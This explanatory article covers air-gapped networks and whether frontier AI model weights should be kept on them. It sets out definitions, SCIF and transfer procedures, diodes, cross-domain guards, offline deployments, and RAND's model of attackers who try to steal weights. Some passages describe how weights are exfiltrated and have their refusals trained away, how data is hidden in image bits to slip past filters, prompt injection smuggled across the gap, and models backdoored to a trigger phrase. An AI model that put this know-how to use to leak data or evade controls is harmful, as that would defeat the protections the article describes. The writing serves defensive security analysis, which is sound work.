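# Air-gapped networks and the debate over using them for AI model weights

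## What is an air gap, and what are model weights?

An air-gapped network is a set of computers with no connection, wired or wireless, to any network outside the set. Information gets in or out only when somebody deliberately moves it, usually by copying files to a disk or USB drive and carrying the drive across. Governments have kept secrets on such networks for decades. More recently, some security researchers have proposed using them to protect model weights, the files of numbers that hold an AI system's abilities, at least for the most capable systems in the world.

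### The official definitions

The main US definition of an air gap comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), whose glossary, CNSSI No. 4009, applies to federal departments and contractors that handle classified information. CNSS (2015) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems at which "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated". A logical connection is any route by which data from one system reaches the other, whatever the medium, so a person has to perform each transfer by hand. CNSS credits the wording to Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007), a reference work for people who write internet standards. In Shirey's example, two computers stand on opposite sides of a room, and someone walks a disk from one to the other.

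The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* collects terms from NIST's own publications and the 2022 edition of the CNSS glossary. People often cite it as a separate authority, but NIST asks readers not to treat the entries as official and to cite the original document instead. Its definition of "air gap" appears to be Shirey's again. In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, Josefowitz (2022) was replying to a colleague who had called the two-condition wording the "CSRC/RFC definition", after NIST's Computer Security Resource Center and the series of internet documents in which Shirey published.

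The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that advises civilian bodies on computer security, gives a shorter definition. CISA's *Explore Terms* defines an air gap as the physical separation or isolation of a system from other systems or networks, and doesn't mention how data crosses. This omission matters if, for example, a camera on one computer automatically reads a stream of barcodes off another computer's screen. No cable joins the machines, so they are separate on a literal reading of CISA's wording, but they are not air-gapped under the CNSS definition because the transfer is automatic. An attacker who controlled the screen could send any data across.

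The argument that Josefowitz had joined began over wireless links. His colleague, Ben Wilson, had suggested adding "or wirelessly" to the condition about physical connection. Josefowitz worried that people would read this as permission to leave a radio in the machine and switch it off in software. He thought that defeating an air gap should require handling the equipment and leaving physical evidence, such as a cable where none should be. One command can turn a radio back on without leaving such evidence.

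Security vendors use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and says the last two give weaker protection. Neither would pass the CNSS test if the equipment still has a cable to the outside. Logical isolation is a better name for separation by software or configuration, such as firewall rules, on equipment that has a physical path to other networks. A true air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and outside networks, so that every transfer is a deliberate act. An air gap is a relation between two systems, so a network can be air-gapped from the internet and still contain thousands of machines that exchange data freely with each other.

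### What people already isolate, and why

Classified government networks are the standard example of air-gapped networks. The danger is that the wrong person will read the information on them, so the US government classifies information by how much harm its disclosure would do. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* explains that "Confidential" covers information whose release could damage national security, with "Secret" and "Top Secret" above it.

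With industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines, the main worry is usually sabotage rather than stolen information. An intruder may do great harm by opening the wrong valve, so some operators cut these systems off from outside networks. IBM gives examples from water, nuclear power and aviation, but a vendor's page is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

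A third long-standing use of air gaps is to protect the root keys of certificate authorities. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a digital certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. Certificate authorities are the companies that sign these certificates, and each relies on a root key, a secret number that browsers trust in advance. Anyone who copied a root key could forge credentials for any site on the web. Certificate authorities can keep the root key locked away because they rarely need it. They use it to sign a few intermediate keys, which they then use for daily signing. The CA/Browser Forum (2021), where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules, considered a motion from Wilson of Mozilla to require that root systems be air-gapped. The rules have not gone quite that far. The CA/Browser Forum's *NCSSR 2.0.5* (2025) defines an air-gapped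 system as one cut off both physically and logically from all others, but it also refers to root systems "Air-Gapped and otherwise", so some evidently are not.

Security engineers group such worries under three goals. Confidentiality means that only authorized people and programs can read the information. Integrity means that nobody can alter it without authorization. Availability means that authorized users can use the system when they need to.

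An air gap helps confidentiality most, because a thief on the internet has no network path for copying the data out. Its effect on integrity is mixed. It blocks remote tampering, but any disk carried in may contain a malicious file, and security fixes arrive late because they must also be carried in by hand. Anyone outside the gap loses availability entirely. How much that matters depends on who the authorized users are. Keeping a root key offline causes almost no inconvenience if it only signs an occasional certificate, but a shop that sells only through its website could not operate behind an air gap.

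### Model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of numbers called weights, which are set through training. The developer starts with random values and has the program predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text. A calculation then shows how far off the prediction was and in which direction each weight should move to reduce the error. The program shifts all the weights slightly and repeats the process on more text until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming is stored only in the weights.

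Running the finished model is called inference. The program combines the input text with the weights through a long series of multiplications to produce one token, then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation to produce the next. Inference doesn't change the weights, but it needs access to all or much of the file. A company with many customers therefore keeps working copies of its weights on many machines.

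A file of model weights is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model, called inference, at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These are 2024 estimates, some based on secondhand reports, but the gap is so wide that large errors would hardly narrow it.

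Exfiltration is the unauthorized copying of data out of a system. A thief who exfiltrates a model's weights does not have to pay for training, collect the data or do the research. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

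An outsider who has a copy of the weights also escapes the developer's supervision. Ordinary customers never have access to the weights. They send text to the developer's computers and get text back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software exchange data with the model. The developer can log those requests, filter out dangerous ones and close the accounts of people who misuse the service, but it can do none of this when someone runs the model from their own copy. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. The effects of that training are stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

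The developer also cannot get the file back. Unlike a stolen password, which its owner can change, stolen weights keep working on any suitable machine, and the thief can make unlimited copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

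Developers of closed models seldom publish how large the files are. RAND estimates that the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, take up terabytes, and it expected them to grow. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's architecture. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive and would take about four and a half hours to send over a network connection of one gigabit per second. RAND nevertheless thinks the size helps the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than a small one.

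All of this concerns closed weights, which a developer keeps secret. Open-weight models have weights that anyone can download, and RAND leaves them out of its analysis because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. They are still the models usually used for AI work on isolated networks. A hospital or a defense ministry can download one, carry it across the gap and run it on records that must not leave the building. The isolation is there to protect those records rather than the model.

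### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), each with all the abilities of the classes below it. It pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should withstand attackers of that class.

| Attacker class | Typical operations | Level that should withstand them |
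|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions | SL5 |

SL1 amounts to the security of an average technology company, with only the measures that are available everywhere. OC3 includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. The attackers in the top class, OC5, are in effect the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and with access that a state has built up over decades. It says only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such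 an attack.

RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts, including government security staff and people from AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each attack against an average technology company. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the matching attack, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. Eight attacks were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that moves beyond SL3 has to prepare for attacks it could previously ignore.

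The table's scores are informed opinion, and the bottom two rows are the least certain. The experts largely agreed about what OC1 to OC3 can do but diverged over OC4 and OC5, which is unsurprising because little about state hacking becomes public. RAND warns that its scores may well understate the threat, partly because many of the national security experts it consulted said that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

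### The question in dispute

The dispute concerns closed weights and the attackers in the bottom two rows of the table. It is about whether companies that develop frontier models should keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, as governments do with their secrets, and how much of their other work would have to move inside too. Thiergart and colleagues would put model development, training and internal use behind an air gap. But today's developers earn much of their income by answering requests over the internet, and RAND notes that this need for constant online access limits how far a commercial model can be isolated. Looser arrangements include logical isolation and schemes that guard the weights more closely than the rest of the laboratory. The two sides disagree over whether a full air gap would protect the weights enough better than these arrangements to justify the added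 expense, slower research and worse service to customers.

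## How does work get done on an air-gapped network?

Anyone can create an air gap by unplugging a cable, but it is expensive and slow to keep phones, visitors and stray files from bridging the gap and to move approved data across it. Governments have published many of their rules for doing this but keep some details secret.

### The room, the terminals and the people

US intelligence agencies handle some of their most restricted material, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), in rooms or buildings called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, sets rules for SCIFs in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive better known as ICD 705. It requires an official to accredit each SCIF before anyone stores, processes or discusses SCI there, though an agency head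 can waive the standard requirements if there is a documented mission need. ICD 705 covers rooms rather than networks, so an air-gapped pumping station doesn't need a SCIF, and a SCIF may contain unclassified phones and computers as well as classified ones.

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) covers the walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing of these facilities (SCIFs). The measures are meant to detect break-ins and prevent outsiders from seeing, overhearing or electronically intercepting the work. The accrediting official assesses the threats at each site and may accept a substitute for a standard measure or require extra ones. According to the specification, manufacturers who advertise prefabricated rooms as built to SCIF standards may be wrong.

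People normally leave their phones and smartwatches outside, because a phone has a microphone, a camera and several radios. The ban has exceptions. The specification's chapter on portable devices covers approved uses as well as prohibitions, and a separate 2024 directive covers electronic medical devices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives*.

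Even a computer with no radio gives off faint radio signals, and an eavesdropper with the right receiver may be able to recover data from them. The Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire* traces the discovery to the Second World War, when Bell Labs engineers found that their encryption devices revealed message patterns this way. The countermeasures, known by the codeword TEMPEST, include keeping equipment away from possible eavesdroppers, shielding the room, and filtering the power and data lines that leave it.

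The shielding requirements for a SCIF are less clear. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* reports growing confusion about them in the industry. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) write in *Leasing SCIF Space* that a 2025 update to ICD 705 requires radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing SCIFs will need a complete rebuild. Their article is a law firm's summary for landlords and tenants, not the official text. They also write that accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, so a company that wanted a SCIF would have to start long before it needed the space.

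Someone who works on several networks may have a separate computer for each. *vCDS*, by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, calls this a "swivel-chair setup" because the operator turns from one machine to the next. A switch can let one keyboard, mouse and screen serve all the machines, but a faulty switch could pass data between them. *Gateways* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, calls for switches that have passed a formal evaluation, and for an especially demanding evaluation if the switch joins a Secret or Top Secret system to a less sensitive one.

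Staff need vetting before they can work inside unsupervised, and visitors need an escort. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023), by a US Air Force veteran who now works for a storage vendor, describes further rules for moving files. Only a "data transfer agent" may move them, using an account used for nothing else. The agent should not be a system administrator or a member of the security staff, so that nobody can both move a file and change the controls on moving files. Portable classified disks also require "two-person integrity", which means two authorized people must stay with the disk until they lock it in a safe with two combinations, each person knowing only one, or until two witnesses see it destroyed.

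### Removable media

Disks and USB drives can carry data in either direction, and all the checking has to happen on the machines at each end. CNSS's *National Policy on Reducing the Risk of Removable Media* (2010), which followed malicious software incidents on US government networks, sets minimum rules for national security systems. Agencies must use government-owned drives from trusted suppliers, encrypt them, and stop computers from automatically running anything on them. Before a drive is plugged in, someone must check on a stand-alone machine that it holds only the necessary files and no malicious software. The drive then takes the label of the most highly classified system it has ever been plugged into. Anyone using it to carry data back out must first erase and rescan it.

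CNSS nevertheless wants agencies to use drives only where the mission requires them. It prefers secured network shares, web portals or cross-domain solutions, even though a network share, unlike a drive, doesn't preserve the air gap. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cross-domain solutions (2019), a drive gives an attacker less to aim at because it connects only temporarily. But if the organization doesn't add its own filtering and record-keeping, a drive may let an attacker into the sensitive network, as infected drives have done before. On SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for Secret information, machines should have their removable-media drives disabled unless a local official approves their use, according to STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), a copy of an official checklist item.

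### Data diodes

A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fiber runs from a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other. The receiving side has no light source, so software cannot make data flow backward.

Most network traffic depends on replies, which a diode blocks. When one computer sends another a file over the internet, the receiver normally confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats any missing pieces. With a diode, a computer on the sending side receives the whole file and retransmits it in a format that needs no reply, and a computer on the far side reassembles it. Because the receiver can't request lost data, the sender may transmit everything twice or add redundant data that the receiver can use to fill gaps.

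Which way a diode should point depends on what the network has to protect. On a network that holds secrets, it usually points inward. Analysts can receive news or sensor readings, and any malware that arrives with them can't send secrets back through the diode. An outward diode would keep malware out of such a network but would still let secrets leave. A power station would point its diode outward, so that head office can see the turbine temperatures but can't send commands to the turbine.

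A diode doesn't inspect the data that passes through it, so a virus can cross as easily as any other data and destroy or alter files on the receiving side. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore warns against relying on a diode without further checks.

### Cross-domain solutions

A cross-domain solution is a device, or set of devices, that inspects data passing between networks of different sensitivity and blocks everything its rules don't explicitly allow. Suppose a planner wants to send a spreadsheet from a Secret network to an unclassified one. The device confirms who the planner is, accepts the file and ends the network connection there, so the original traffic never reaches the other network. Filters check that the file really is a spreadsheet, follows the rules of its format, and contains no forbidden markings or keywords. Another program may convert it to a plain table, which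 removes any hidden macros (small programs inside the file). A person may also have to approve it. The device then opens a new connection to the unclassified network and delivers the result.

These systems can work in one direction or both. The Australian Signals Directorate requires two-way systems to have a separate path and independent checks for each direction. The risks differ because an incoming file may contain malware and an outgoing file may contain secrets. A common arrangement uses one diode for each path, with filters on either side.

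The filters work best on simple data. An uncompressed 12-megapixel photograph contains 36 million color values, and changing the last bit of each could hide 4.5 megabytes with no visible difference. The Australian Signals Directorate says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data like this, so a cross-domain solution that handles complex files can only reduce the rate at which secrets leak. Human reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as the files become longer or more frequent.

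The same guidance says that running a cross-domain solution is likely to cost significantly more than running other systems of similar scale, but gives no figure. Daughety and colleagues, who work at the US Air Force and two universities, also call existing products expensive and say they must be redesigned for each new setting. They say that passing very large datasets through a guard slows the work so much that it becomes ineffective. They were proposing a rival design, so they had reason to stress these faults, but the problem with large datasets matters for AI because one model can fill a terabyte.

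A network with a two-way guard may be very secure, but "air-gapped" is the wrong word for it. The guard is physically connected to both networks and transfers data automatically, so the network fails both conditions of the CNSS definition. A remote attacker can also probe the guard at any hour, and a flaw in its software could open a path without anyone touching the equipment. Usage is inconsistent even within the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, which describes a cross-domain solution as "maintaining the air gap" but also lists it among permanent connections. The case for keeping the name is that the guard blocks traffic by default and never passes on the original connection. It may also be safer than a USB drive that nobody has properly checked. A network with a diode fails the definition as well, although a diode's one-way guarantee doesn't rest on software.

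### Bringing in a model and taking out a result

Suppose a team on a Secret network wants to use a 1 TB open-weight model (about 500 billion weights at two bytes each). The team also needs the software libraries that run the model. The steps below combine government rules with practitioners' accounts.

The team starts by downloading everything to an internet-connected computer. Downloading the model takes about 2.2 hours at 1 Gbit/s. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run such models, documents such a transfer for its model-serving software. The user downloads a model to a folder, copies the folder to the isolated system and starts the software there without an account key or a connection to NVIDIA's servers. In NVIDIA's example, a single command copies the folder across the gap, but on a classified network this step makes up most of the procedure.

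The team next checks the publisher's digital signature, if there is one. A program computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the hash that the publisher signed. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the publisher signed it, but the file could already have been unsafe at that point.

The files then go to a separate staging area, where the team holds and screens them before they may enter the network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026) requires teams to scan manual imports for malicious and active content and quarantine anything that fails. A careful team could also borrow from the agency's stricter rules for gateways by using several antivirus engines, unpacking compressed archives and running programs in a sealed test environment to see what they do.

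Those checks suit the libraries, which are programs, but are much less useful for the weights. The team can confirm that the file format holds only numbers, since some model formats can also carry executable code. But a person reading one weight per second would need nearly 16,000 years to finish, and an antivirus scan won't show whether somebody trained the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in staging until it has passed automated and human review, but they concede that current detection methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

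Once the scans are finished, the team writes the approved files to an encrypted drive. The team can instead use discs and lock them so that nobody can add anything later, but 1 TB would fill 20 two-layer Blu-ray discs. Next, a second person reviews the file list, the scan results and the reason for the request, and approves the transfer. If the drive is going to another site, the security officer there needs advance notice and will probably want another scan. Staff then escort the carrier to the data transfer agent.

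Inside, the agent computes the hash again and compares it with the original value, which the team could bring on paper. If the two match, the agent loads the model onto the servers. The drive now carries a Secret label, so it stays inside unless someone erases or destroys it under the rules. The agent then logs who authorized the transfer, what was moved, where it came from and went, and when, why and how it was moved.

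By this point the machines have read or copied the full terabyte about seven times: the download, the signature check, two antivirus scans, the writing of the drive, the second hash check and the final copy. At 1 Gbit/s this takes about 16 hours, and faster drives would shorten it. The human steps are harder to estimate, as neither Electronic Design nor the Australian Signals Directorate gives a typical time for them. How long they take depends largely on the queue for approval. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, says that only "a strictly limited list" of people may approve transfers, so waiting is likely. For a whole model, copying could therefore be a significant part of the delay. But a 5 MB fix to one library copies in a fraction of a second, so almost all of the wait is for scanning and approval.

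The team runs the model and writes a two-page summary to send to an unclassified network. The file is only a few kilobytes, so how long the transfer takes depends entirely on review. The author saves it as plain text, which leaves few places to hide anything. DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent Authorization Form* (2020), from the US agency that oversees security at defense contractors, lists plain text, web pages and three image formats as authorized. One of the image formats, BMP, is usually uncompressed, so it has the same weakness as the photograph described earlier.

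Software then searches the file for classified terms and for tricks such as black text on a black background. If the team plans to use a flash drive, a checklist from DSS, DCSA's predecessor, also calls for a file-cleaning tool from the National Security Agency. An expert in the subject reads both pages of the summary in full and attests that nothing in it is classified. For large documents, an older US procedure, *Trusted Download*, requires reviewing at least 20% of the output. A reviewer who did only that minimum would miss a randomly placed secret sentence four times out of five.

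Under the Australian rules, someone approved by the chief information security officer must also authorize the export and digitally sign it. Whoever carries out the transfer validates the signature, repeats the keyword search and logs the export. Staff must verify all transfer logs for Secret and Top Secret systems at least monthly. This check may reveal a leak, but possibly weeks after the file has left the system.

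### What the network needs inside

Programmers usually install a library with one command, which fetches it from a public collection on the internet along with any other libraries it depends on. Behind an air gap, that command fails unless the organization keeps its own copy of all or part of the collection, called a package mirror. A larger mirror has more files to screen, but researchers using a smaller one will have to request missing libraries more often.

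The network also needs its own versions of services that office computers usually get from elsewhere. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports on Australian guidance from July 2026 that operators of essential services should be able to run for three months in complete isolation. The guidance lists shared services that can undermine the separation, including login systems, the directories that translate computer names into network addresses, digital certificates and clocks. Isolated machines that take their time from an outside server are connected to it. Without a common clock, their clocks drift apart and their logs show events in conflicting orders, and a computer with the wrong date may reject a valid certificate.

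Heidi Hutchison of the Australian Signals Directorate told iTnews that a company might manage a week or two without its billing system but would feel the effects after three months. She expects operators to need extra investment, though she gave no figure. An organization with an air-gapped network also has to store and read its own security logs, because an outside monitoring company can't see them over the internet.

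Security patches are a continuing problem because they arrive late. If a team imports updates once a month, a patch waits about 15 days on average before anyone starts screening it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch and work out which flaw it fixes. The delay is less dangerous than it would be on a public web server, because attackers can't reach the isolated machines over the internet, but a malicious file that got past the staging area could exploit publicly known flaws. Importing every patch immediately is also risky. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that routine maintenance and patching can themselves compromise an air-gapped network. A team can import urgent fixes separately and leave the rest for the monthly batch, although each extra import is another chance to let in something malicious.

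## How does full isolation differ from flexible network isolation for offline AI work?

Offline AI work means running a model on machines that an organization controls, without sending requests to an AI company's servers. It doesn't always need an air gap. A hospital that wants to keep patient records away from outside companies may be content with a firewall that its own staff can adjust, while a weapons laboratory may want no cable to the outside. People call both arrangements "isolated", but the hospital's is much easier to undo.

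### Degrees of isolation

The table runs roughly from the loosest arrangement to the strictest. The times are rough estimates for someone who already has the necessary access.

| Arrangement | What enforces it | Who can change it, and how fast | What still leaves | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private cloud network with listed exceptions | The cloud provider's software | The customer's administrators or the provider, in minutes | Traffic to the listed services, often including name lookups, telemetry, license checks and update requests | Everyday work on confidential business data |
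| Deny-by-default egress | Firewall rules | Network administrators, in minutes | Only what the list allows, which often includes name lookups and update requests | Sensitive records, where the work still needs a few outside services |
| Sandbox without internet | Software on a host machine that is usually connected | Whoever administers the host, in seconds or minutes | Nothing directly, though the host may send telemetry and fetch updates | Running untrusted programs and testing AI agents |
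| Site that connects at intervals | A switch, a timer or a lack of coverage | Staff on site, in minutes | Nothing between connections, then stored telemetry, license renewals and update requests all at once | Ships, mines and field camps |
| One-way link | A data diode | Someone on site who replaces or rewires equipment, in hours | Nothing through an inward link; whatever operators choose to send through an outward one | Bringing news into a secret network, or reporting readings from a power station |
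| Full air gap | The absence of any connection, plus rules on what people carry | Someone on site who installs a cable or radio, in minutes | Only what people carry out | Classified records and other work that rarely needs anything from outside |

A private cloud network is a group of machines that a customer rents in a provider's data center. The provider's software blocks outsiders from connecting to the machines, with listed exceptions that let the machines reach chosen services. Deny-by-default egress blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. An organization can use both at once. A sandbox is a smaller enclosure, usually a virtual computer running on a real one, where a program can run without access to anything outside it.

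Even a tightly restricted network may send out small automatic messages. A program looking up an internet address may send the name to an outside directory. Software may also send its maker reports on faults and usage, known as telemetry, check that the customer has paid for a license, or request updates, which reveals the version in use. These messages need not contain patient records, but each requires an outside connection. Katonic, which sells AI software for isolated sites, warns that most modern AI systems rely on a constant connection for such purposes and fail without one.

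The main practical difference is whether someone has to be in the building to undo the isolation. Plugging in a cable takes no longer than editing a firewall rule, but an administrator, or a thief with the administrator's password, can edit the rule from another country. Flexible isolation does save a lot of time. A researcher behind a firewall can get a new software library minutes after an administrator approves the source, whereas one behind an air gap has to wait for screening and a courier.

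A site that connects at intervals is harder to classify. If a timer opens the link, the isolation is logical even when no data is moving. If someone unplugs the cable between sessions, no data can leave until it is plugged back in, but malicious software can collect data and send it in the next session. A ship that connects for an hour a day is offline almost 96% of the time, but at 1 Gbit/s it can send 450 GB in that hour.

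### Telling an air gap from a product name

Local AI Master (2026), a tutorial website, proposes a useful test: an air-gapped AI system has no routable path (one that network traffic can follow) to any internet-connected system "at any time". This rules out firewalls, virtual private networks (encrypted connections across a public network) and the ship. The site allows one-way diodes, so its test is looser than the CNSS definition.

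A buyer could start by tracing every cable and radio, including those on equipment the AI system shares with other systems. The buyer could then ask who repairs the system when it fails at night. If the vendor's engineers can log in from their own offices, the system can be reached from outside. Someone should carry in updates and license renewals on a disk or drive. No command should be able to open a connection to the outside.

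Products that combine several models need another check, because some of the models may not run locally. An assistant might run its language model locally but send recordings to an outside service for transcription. VIDIZMO, a vendor of such systems, says every class of model has to run locally in a real disconnected deployment. VIDIZMO has an interest in a definition that its own product meets, but the requirement applies to any product, because a single outside call breaks the air gap.

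Vendors often say that a product "does not require" a connection. This means the software can run offline, but the customer may still connect it. An inspection therefore has to cover the particular installation as well as the product's documentation.

### Running a model offline

A server can run a model without the internet if it has the weights, a program that performs the calculation, and chips with enough memory. According to NVIDIA's documentation, its model-serving software can load the weights from a cache, which is a folder of previously downloaded material, or from a folder prepared for one model. Either way, it loads a "profile", a version of the model set up for particular hardware. The team has to pick the right profile before moving the files onto the isolated network, because the software can't download another one later. Once the model is running, other programs on that network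 can send it requests much as they would to an online service.

NVIDIA's example also shows why running offline differs from being air-gapped. The instructions only involve copying the files into another folder on the same computer. They don't include a step for disconnecting it from the network, so a customer could follow them all on a laptop with its Wi-Fi on.

Google sells both kinds of isolation under one product name, Google Distributed Cloud. Google describes the connected form as a way to bring its cloud infrastructure closer to where customers produce and use their data. The air-gapped form runs on the customer's premises without needing a connection to Google. An on-premises system is therefore not necessarily isolated, because it may still depend on an outside connection.

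For the air-gapped version, Google surveys the site for space, power and cooling, then sends a design to a hardware maker, which ships complete racks. The customer downloads the software elsewhere, carries it in on a portable drive and checks its hash. Google lists SHA256 and MD5 as options, but SHA256 is the better choice because researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. The customer also needs an offline copy of the manual.

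Administrators run the system through what Google calls a local control plane, the software inside the site that starts, stops and configures the machines. Many cloud products keep this software at the provider, which must stay connected to manage them. Google says the air-gapped racks are "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" and can run its own AI models. By Google's description, the product passes the tests for remote repair and updates. Whether an installation is air-gapped still depends on the customer, who could connect the racks to an office network that reaches the internet.

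Another company may operate the equipment. Bharti Airtel, an Indian telecommunications company, sells an air-gapped cloud built on Google's platform to defense and government customers. According to TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, the service can read scanned documents, translate and transcribe speech, and find objects or faces in video. Airtel's own staff manage it on site, and Google supports Airtel rather than the end customer. Airtel also offers a version for field use where connections are poor. Customers no longer send their data to an outside provider, but they still have to vet the Airtel staff who work inside the isolated network.

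This kind of deployment works well for analyzing documents already on the isolated network. The preprint *Design and Evaluation of a Secure Air-Gapped LLM-Based Intelligence Analysis Framework* describes a system for intelligence analysts built around a model with roughly 400 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 800 GB, the combined memory of ten 80 GB chips. The system uses retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the analysts' files can change every day without anyone retraining or replacing the model. The system would work much less well for a task that depends on this morning's news, unless the network had an inward diode.

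The model is only part of what an online service provides. Galpin-Swan (2026), in *Disconnected AI, more than just GPUs and open models*, lists login controls, monitoring, audit records and task-coordination software among what an organization must rebuild inside the boundary. He argues that large cloud platforms get good results with modest effort because they include these pieces ready-made, and that open models on local machines need much more careful design to come close. He works for DXC Technology, which sells that design work, and he offers no measurements. Still, a team that budgets only for chips will probably underestimate the job.

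### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Isolated networks mostly run open-weight models, but some run closed ones. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a US government supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which all work on nuclear weapons, would share it. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network.

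Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative brought the model's weights in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Scientists first used the model for many kinds of research. Moving it to the secure network then allowed weapons work but cut off a number of existing projects, which was one big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less restricted science. Vox dates the move to August, while the laboratory says only that it came earlier in the year.

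Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory used the words "air gap" in these announcements. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet. That description fits a true air gap, but guards or diodes could still link the system to other government networks. The network probably extends beyond one building, since its users include scientists at Sandia in Albuquerque and at Livermore, near San Francisco.

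OpenAI can't supervise this model the way it does its online service, because requests don't pass through its servers. The agreement relies on people instead. OpenAI said it would support the nuclear security work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Human reviewers can discuss what a project is for, but they are less likely than an automatic filter to catch one dangerous request among thousands.

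### Protecting the customer's data or the developer's weights

The case for air-gapped AI usually starts with the customer's data. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, make this case in *Securing Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper sponsored by the Air Force. They object that a cloud provider can see everything its customers ask, and they cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. They also cite laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a reason not to send data to foreign companies. They recommend running models on isolated networks for defense, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

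Their strongest argument is that a provider can't read or lose requests it never receives. The legal argument supports local control more clearly than it supports an air gap, because a connected server in the right country can also meet a rule about where data must stay.

Viggh and Tsagaratos also list prompt injection and hidden bias among the risks of cloud models. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a report. If an analyst carries such a report across the gap, the model inside may still follow the instructions. The gap would keep the model from sending secrets to the attacker, but not from giving the analyst a false summary. Bias learned in training is stored in the weights, so it crosses the gap with them.

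Developers of closed models, by contrast, want isolation to keep people from stealing the weights. The two purposes can conflict because a ministry that wants to protect its records regards the AI company as an outsider, while the company wants to protect its weights from everyone at the ministry who can reach the servers.

Putting a closed model on the ministry's isolated network serves the ministry's purpose, but it doesn't protect the copies the developer keeps on connected machines, and it adds another copy with another custodian. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 1% chance of stealing them from one isolated customer. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%. With 20 isolated customers, it is 1 − (0.95 × 0.99²⁰), or about 22%.

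These figures are invented, and the risks probably aren't independent, since one design flaw could affect every site. But an extra copy can't make theft less likely while the old copies stay where they are. The added risk may be very small if the copy is at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which is probably harder to rob than an AI company. It could be much larger for a commercial customer with less experience guarding secrets.

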